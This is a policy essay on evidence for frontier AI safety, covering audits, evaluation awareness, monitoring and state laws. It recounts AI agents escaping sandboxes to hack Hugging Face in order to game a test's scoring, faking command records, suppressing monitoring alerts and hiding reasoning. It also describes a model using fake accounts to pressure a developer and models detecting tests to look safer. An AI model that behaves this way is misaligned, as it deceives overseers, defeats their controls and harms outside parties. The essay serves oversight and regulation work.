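*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure closer to what an official needs, from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document describing the model's testing. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that doing so had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

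Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission. Suppose the audits had found misconduct in 2% of transcripts. Without awareness of the test, the rate could be anywhere from 2%, if awareness had prevented no misconduct, to 45%, if it had prevented misconduct in all of the 43%. The true rate is probably much closer to 2%, since many choices have nothing to do with misconduct, but the published percentage is not enough to determine it.

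OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes more signs of this awareness than before.

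Examiners cannot count on a model to write down its suspicions. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

There is some direct evidence that familiarity with tests inflates safety scores. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Such texts are common online and presumably end up in pre-training data, so some inflation could be unintentional. The experiment does not establish how large the effect is in a frontier model.

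During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both later found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because better training had worked or because they had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The dispute is hard to settle from behaviour alone because the newer models' good behaviour fits both explanations.

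Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Some models also mention simulations in real use, so excusing Mythos 5 because it may have thought the developer was part of one would mean excusing real attacks too.

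An examiner can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic cautions that its auditors search for interesting failures and often adjust the scenario to suit the model, so the rates they find are rough estimates. Experts interviewed for AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour provide meaningful evidence. A sensible rule would require examiners to report the scenario along with the failure and say whether anything like it could plausibly happen in use.

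### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a number. Take again the official who starts with a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and assumes that aligned models always pass. This time, suppose that misaligned ones pass 90% of the time because they usually recognise the examination. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a frontier model. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

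(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 9%

The examination has barely changed the official's estimate. If misaligned models pass only 30% of the time, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%.

| How often misaligned models pass | Chance of misalignment before the test | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1% |
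| 30% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Arvan's argument is correct for the top row, where a pass provides no evidence that a model is safe, but it does not account for the other rows. How often misaligned models pass depends on the model, the test and the examiner, and in the planted-secret experiments the rate was well below 100% for the secrets planted. If examiners missed secrets as often as the agent in *AuditBench* did, and raised no false alarms, a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 6.7% with only a chat window and to 4.5% with the best tool.

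That is a real improvement, though a small one for a model that will control a power grid. An official who wanted the chance below one in a thousand would need an examination that misaligned models pass less than 1% of the time. By the rule of three, examiners could demonstrate this only by catching 300 out of 300 models with planted secrets, and *AuditBench* has 56. The demonstration would also cover only planted secrets, which may be easier or harder to find than whatever a model picks up by accident. The part of Arvan's argument that survives is that nobody knows which row of the table applies to the misalignment people fear most.

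False alarms also matter. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned, and examiners catch 10% of those but wrongly fail 5% of aligned models. A model that fails then has only an 18% chance of being misaligned. An official might still be right to keep it off a power grid, but the developer would have good grounds to demand a second examination.

### Does looking inside help?

Supporters of interpretability argue that a model which has learned to act well in tests may still carry some internal sign of what it is doing. Critics doubt that anyone will be able to read such signs in time. One approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual units and the circuits they form. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that more than a decade of work on this approach had yielded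 almost nothing of lasting use.

Part of their argument is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly all of that information. The omissions will mostly be exceptions and unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour tends to occur. This is the article's most worrying point for an examiner, because a hidden aim that shows only rarely is one of those exceptions.

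They also review the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that a single unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried another collection of text. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the units behind one task in the model Chinchilla, but their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into individual concepts, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind cut back its work on them in March 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoders gave their auditing agent little help with any type of model.

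This is a strong case against relying on complete explanations, but a weaker one against looking inside models at all, which Hendrycks and Hiscott do not argue against. They favour "representation engineering", which looks for patterns across many units at once and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. A deception probe does something very similar, and it can be useful even if nobody ever works out how the model functions.

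Some researchers on the other side have moved in this direction. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described how his team turned towards tasks on which it can measure progress with today's models. Anthropic reports training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and considers such techniques helpful for detecting unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. But in a December 2026 update on the priorities of the company's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey conceded that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. He described the translation tools as good enough to underpin monitors that Anthropic already runs, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

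Legislators should take that last judgment seriously because the team that builds the tools has every reason to think well of them. For now, an internal sign of deception is a good reason to delay a model's release while someone investigates. The absence of such a sign should count for little unless the examiners have shown how often they detect one in models with known secrets.

### The access examiners would need

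Outside examiners currently have much less access and information than these experiments required. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how far it could automate AI research. METR could send requests to the model and had some information from Anthropic, which had an opportunity to edit the summary. Three METR researchers had less to work with when they examined Anthropic's case that its models would not misbehave in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. They expect later reviews to have different terms. Still, this arrangement depends on the goodwill of the company under review,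 and current laws do little to reduce that dependence.

A law that required a model to pass an examination before release would have to give examiners access to the model's weights and internal activity, which probes require. It should also let them train copies of the model, because that was the only method in the sandbagging game that reliably brought out hidden abilities. Examiners can do both on the developer's own computers, so the weights can stay there.

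Examiners would also need saved versions of the model from earlier in its training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, with tools comparable to those of its own safety researchers. They could check the saved versions for scheming or evaluation awareness and track how these change. If the model behaved better in tests as it got better at recognising them, the examiner would have reason to distrust the improvement. An examiner with only the finished model would see just the good conduct. With access to the model's internals, examiners could also test this more directly by suppressing the activity linked to recognising a test and seeing whether the model then behaves worse. That would supply the figure that cheema found missing from Anthropic's system card.

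Time also limits what audits can find. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models that are small by today's standards and still got most of them wrong. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that audits already take a lot of staff time and that it is hard to know whether an audit has caught everything. If an audit had to finish within a week or two to suit a product launch, a pass would provide almost no evidence that the model was safe.

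Regulators can address part of that second difficulty by testing an organisation before accepting its verdict on a real model. They could send it a batch of models, some with planted secrets and some without, and publish how many of the models with secrets it caught and how many of the others it wrongly flagged. Once results were published, an organisation that passed every model would soon go out of business. The secrets would have to change each time so that organisations could not prepare for them. Officials could use the measured rates in Bayes' rule, at least for the kinds of secret in the batch.

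Examining a model before release protects the public only if the model cannot reach them during the examination. Mythos 5 put pressure on a real developer during a test, so the law would have to set standards for containing the model as well as for questioning it. Timing also matters, because if the examination takes place just before public release, the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

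## Incidents, monitoring and harm before release

If nobody can confirm that a model is safe, legislators could still let its developer run it, as long as somebody monitors it and can stop it. This requires no proof of safety and no judgment about the model's aims, but people have to notice trouble and act on it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI had security monitoring, staff on call and the ability to shut its models down. Its AI agents still broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI learned of it about a week later.

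### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. To find out how dangerous its models could be, the company had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes all got their software from one internal store, and the agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

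They then used exposed login credentials and undiscovered software flaws to get into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

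The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

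Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the research model. The harm also occurred during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test many regulators want developers to run before release.

### The warnings before July 19

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. By then, OpenAI had already had several chances to stop its agents.

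| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
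| July 5 | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

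Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these warnings or failed to act on them. The June 27 alert is the most troubling for anyone who wants to rely on monitoring, because the tool worked, the right people investigated, and they traced the activity to the right test two weeks before the break-in. They could have stopped it but decided not to, so a faster off switch would not have helped.

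OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misconduct.

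### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of it by July 25. In August it paused some training of models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

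On September 20, another agent escaped containment during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, and resumed training on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

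OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI in October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack their own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

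These are substantial improvements, but the 35 seconds covers only the last step. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to judge the alert, so about an hour could pass before anyone gives the order. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack went on for days. The company had tested its containment before July and was wrong about it twice in three months, which is a good reason for outsiders to test it as well.

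### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit asks a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

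Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings in May and June support that. OpenAI can answer that its agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws, but by July they had already broken into the same store once.

A lawsuit like this does not require anyone to define a safe model in advance, and a court could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and an order would bind only one company. If the agents had caused a blackout instead of copying some code, neither an order nor the forfeited profits would have undone the damage.

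### Is a check before release too late?

Three years before the break-in, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that release is too late to start protecting the public. Korzekwa compares many proposed AI rules with those for cars. A faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road, so inspectors can wait until the car is finished. Korzekwa thinks this approach fails for advanced AI, partly because inspectors cannot reliably judge the finished system. In one experiment, a researcher tested each mutant of a simulated organism separately to remove those that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

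Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI system can do serious harm while its developer is still building or testing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in its containment or manipulating staff. The Hugging Face case is now a clear example. It only partly fits Korzekwa's explanation that advanced AI will tend to seek influence outside its intended domain, because the agents' actions were mostly aimed at passing a test. Persistent agents, impossible tasks and an insecure sandbox were enough to produce the incident. This strengthens the case for early rules, since it no longer depends on a disputed theory about power-seeking.

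In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, David Janků adds that even if a company decides a model is too dangerous to release, someone could steal it from the company's computers or release it by mistake. He therefore wants policymakers to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development starts. But nobody can guarantee the safety of a model that does not exist yet, so the requirement would amount to a ban on any system it covered.

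Legislators could take the less drastic option of regulating what happens inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so developers can evidently tell these stages apart. But the law would have to cover training and testing, because the break-in happened during a test and the first messages between agents appeared in training runs in May. A rule that applied only once staff started using a model for their work would not have covered either.

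A better starting point is when a model gets tools that let it act on other computers. OpenAI now does something close to this. It monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training.

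The main objection is the work and delay involved. OpenAI says its own changes took a great deal of engineering work and delayed its research. But a company that accepts such delays voluntarily can lose ground to competitors that do not, which is a good argument for requiring all companies to accept them.

### Checks before an action and reviews afterwards

Monitoring software can check an action before it takes effect or review it later. Checking first can prevent harm but slows the agent down, so developers may reserve it for the riskiest actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review any action that needs special permission, then block it or ask the user. This reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI tried it on records from the Hugging Face incident. On a power grid, a similar check could refuse any command that would overload a line, while a later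 review could only help explain the resulting blackout.

Later review works better against harm that takes many steps. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each harmful step, and its misses are independent. A harmful act that takes one step gets past it half the time, but one that takes ten steps gets past it only about once in a thousand times:

(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024

The Hugging Face attack took thousands of steps over several days, so even a poor monitor would have had many chances to catch it. But a monitor that missed one step would be more likely to miss others, because a disguise that works once will probably work again.

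Someone or something also has to respond to the alerts. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alarms a day and will soon start dismissing them. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut models down automatically. That is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. But a false alarm that switched off a grid controller during a storm could cause a blackout, so the law would also have to require human operators who are ready to take over.

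Agents can also interfere with monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it, and other research in which agents hid their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages. At Hugging Face, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were only small trials, but they are a good reason to keep monitors and logs on machines that the agents cannot reach.

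OpenAI has tested its newer monitoring by replaying cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. An outside examiner might reasonably have rated one of the missed cases as more serious, because the model had tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computers.

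### Written reasoning as evidence

Investigators could work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents had written down their reasoning. Even agents that were trying to fake the record of their actions made little apparent effort to fake their reasoning. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so the models may never have learned to adjust it for whoever reads it.

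A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence. Suppose the developer penalises the model for taking shortcuts in training and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them, and anyone who reads only the reasoning will think the model has improved. Großmann cites research which found that training a model against monitors that read its reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehaviour.

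If a law fined developers for every sign of bad intent in a model's reasoning, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to stop writing such things down. A better monitoring rule would require developers to preserve the reasoning and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised it. Even then, the reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models learn to do more work without writing it out, as GPT-6 Astra already does with some mathematics problems.

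### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record actual harm, so their value doesn't depend on whether a test was realistic. A good report can also help other developers fix the same weakness. After the break-in, METR set out what an investigation should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, which training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

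METR's own investigation was narrower. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions with the investigators, who could not query the main model and did not examine the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also admit that, while drafting, they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, a concern that investigators with a legal right of access would not have.

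A regulator learns of an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises what it is and decides to report it. OpenAI noticed agents misusing its systems in May but did not recognise how serious this was, and it discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Some details remained undisclosed even after the two reports on the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but even a correct count of known incidents would not show how many others there had been.

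Suppose a company has five serious incidents a year, and each has a one in ten chance of reaching the regulator. The chance that the regulator hears of none is

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59%

A clean record would then be very weak evidence of safety. If each incident had a 90% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only one in 100,000, and a clean record would be strong evidence. Legal duties to report can therefore make an absence of reports more informative, but only if companies also look for incidents. A regulator should be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they report, because the company that looks hardest may well report the most.

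A clean record also doesn't show how likely a disaster is if that kind of disaster has never had a chance to happen. If no AI model has ever controlled a power grid, AI controllers will have caused no blackouts, however dangerous they are. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be "the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but more capable agents could well be better at hiding what they do, in which case fewer incidents would come to light.

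### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring can replace advance proof only if people can stop the system before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

An insurer whose model handles claims can easily meet this requirement. A wrongly refused customer can complain, and the insurer can reopen the case and pay. Reviewing a sample of decisions every week may be enough, as long as somebody can find and correct the earlier mistakes. The police patrol software that Großmann discusses also causes harm slowly enough for monitoring to help, though nobody can undo every unjustified stop.

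Some harms leave almost no time to intervene. A chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent are out of the developer's control as soon as someone has read them, and so is a model that has copied its own weights to a stranger's computer. For these harms, the law has to require safeguards that work before the act, such as a filter, a gate or a limit on what the system can reach. If none of these is reliable enough, monitoring does not justify allowing the use.

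Regulators can use drills to measure how long a company takes to stop misconduct. They could stage incidents at random times, without warning the staff on duty. By the rule of three, a company that stopped 300 out of 300 staged incidents in time would have shown, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time on incidents of that kind. A drill on June 27 might have revealed that OpenAI's staff would see the alert and let the test continue.

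A model that hides its misbehaviour might do better in drills than in real use, because staged incidents may be easier to spot than the ones it causes. An official could accept that risk for a model that only advises a power grid's operators, since people would still make each decision. A model that controls the switches itself can cause a blackout before anyone reads an alert, so it should not run without a separate device that blocks dangerous commands.

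## What existing laws and company safety cases accept as evidence

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering developers of frontier models. These laws mostly require a company to assess its own models, describe how it did so and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to show that a model is aligned. At the end of 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force.

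| Law | Duties start | Models covered | What the developer must do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or named by the EU's AI Office | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
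| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

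### The European Union's rules

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American policy institute CSIS, notes that the AI Act lets a developer carry out the required evaluation itself. The Act also gives little detail about what a good evaluation involves. A voluntary code of practice supplies that detail, and companies that sign it commit to using outside evaluators unless their model is similar enough to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

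Both exceptions are risky if a model might be hiding misbehaviour, because a model that resembles a safe one in tests may not be safe. The second exception also means that a shortage of qualified evaluators leads to less scrutiny, when it could be a reason to delay. Companies still objected that the code went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

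The code is stricter about incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen under the five-day rule.

### California's first year

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

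The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The law lets the company choose the thresholds and tests but requires it to follow its framework. A company could therefore be fined for running only twelve of the twenty tests it promised, but not for promising just five and running them all.

By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can lawfully report that no outsiders took part. The law also applies before release, when the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among several late concessions, along with a cut in the maximum penalty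 from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties.

According to the same analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of the year. Nobody has reported that the break-in killed or injured anyone, or did anything like $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their commands, but the company's lawyers could dispute whether the rest of the definition applied. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of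 discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the law covers. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, all made by OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic has no model on that list but published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

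*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published about a year after the California law passed, defends the law's general approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law leaves it to them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues see this as a way to gather evidence for later laws without committing to rules that may soon be out of date. They also say that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

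This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, but the law relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives risk summaries, and the attorney general can sue, but the act gives neither a right to examine a model. The public cannot yet judge the first year's incident reports either, because the office's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and it will combine the reports and leave out names.

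Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it also provided for outside safety determinations. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness, because it too covers only models above a computing threshold.

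### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text follows California's law almost word for word. The most useful change is to the deadline for reporting incidents. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company whose staff saw the warning signs but did not put them together would find it harder to argue that the 72 hours had not started.

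New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the rule resembles a licence, it gives officials no information about the model. The office that runs the scheme can write further rules, though, and could use them to ask for safety information.

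Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may allow access only on its own premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

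The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the framework requires staff to review every severe alert within an hour, the auditor can check the logs. The audit does not have to establish whether the model is safe. The closest it comes is checking compliance with another duty in the same part of the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could compare a published claim of low risk with the company's internal test results. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and statements by a company deceived by a model would usually qualify.

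A yearly audit may also happen months after a model is deployed, and the developer still chooses the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify, because traditional auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. With so few auditors available, losing a client could hurt one badly, which is a reason for the state to assign auditors itself.

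### Federal review without published standards

In spring 2026 the White House considered going further than any of these states. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let developers release certain models only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June instead created the voluntary review described earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, also has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

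The review may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this among the open questions in July, along with how the review would work and which models it would cover. In October the finished framework was still unpublished, and Conner was asking who had access to it and whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even the order's own test, which measures cyber ability, would reveal little about a model's aims. A licensing system can use demanding or lenient standards, but outsiders can't tell which if they can't read them.

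The administration signed a separate agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on September 29 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). In October the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. By December 31, each company has to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models.

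These auditors could look at the models themselves, which the Illinois law does not require. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until January to agree on control standards. They are therefore due to hire their auditors before they settle standards that the auditors might apply.

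### How a safety case works

A safety case gives a reviewer more to examine than a summary of test results. It starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. An argument then explains why the claim follows from certain facts, each supported by evidence. A good case also includes the strongest objections to the argument, called rebuttals, and answers them.

Suppose a company wants its model to operate the switches of a regional power grid, with a separate device that blocks dangerous commands. The first draft of its safety case might look like this:

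- **Claim:** the model will cause no more than one regional blackout in a thousand years of operation.
- **Argument:** the model can cause a blackout only by sending a dangerous command that the device fails to block. If it sends at most ten such commands a year, and the device misses at most one in 10,000, the expected number of blackouts is at most 10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000 a year.
- **Evidence about the model:** it ran for a year alongside human operators without controlling anything, and proposed four dangerous commands. If such commands occur at random, the true rate is below about nine a year, with 95% confidence.
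- **Evidence about the device:** it blocked all 30,000 dangerous commands that testers sent it. By the rule of three, it misses at most one in 10,000, again with 95% confidence.

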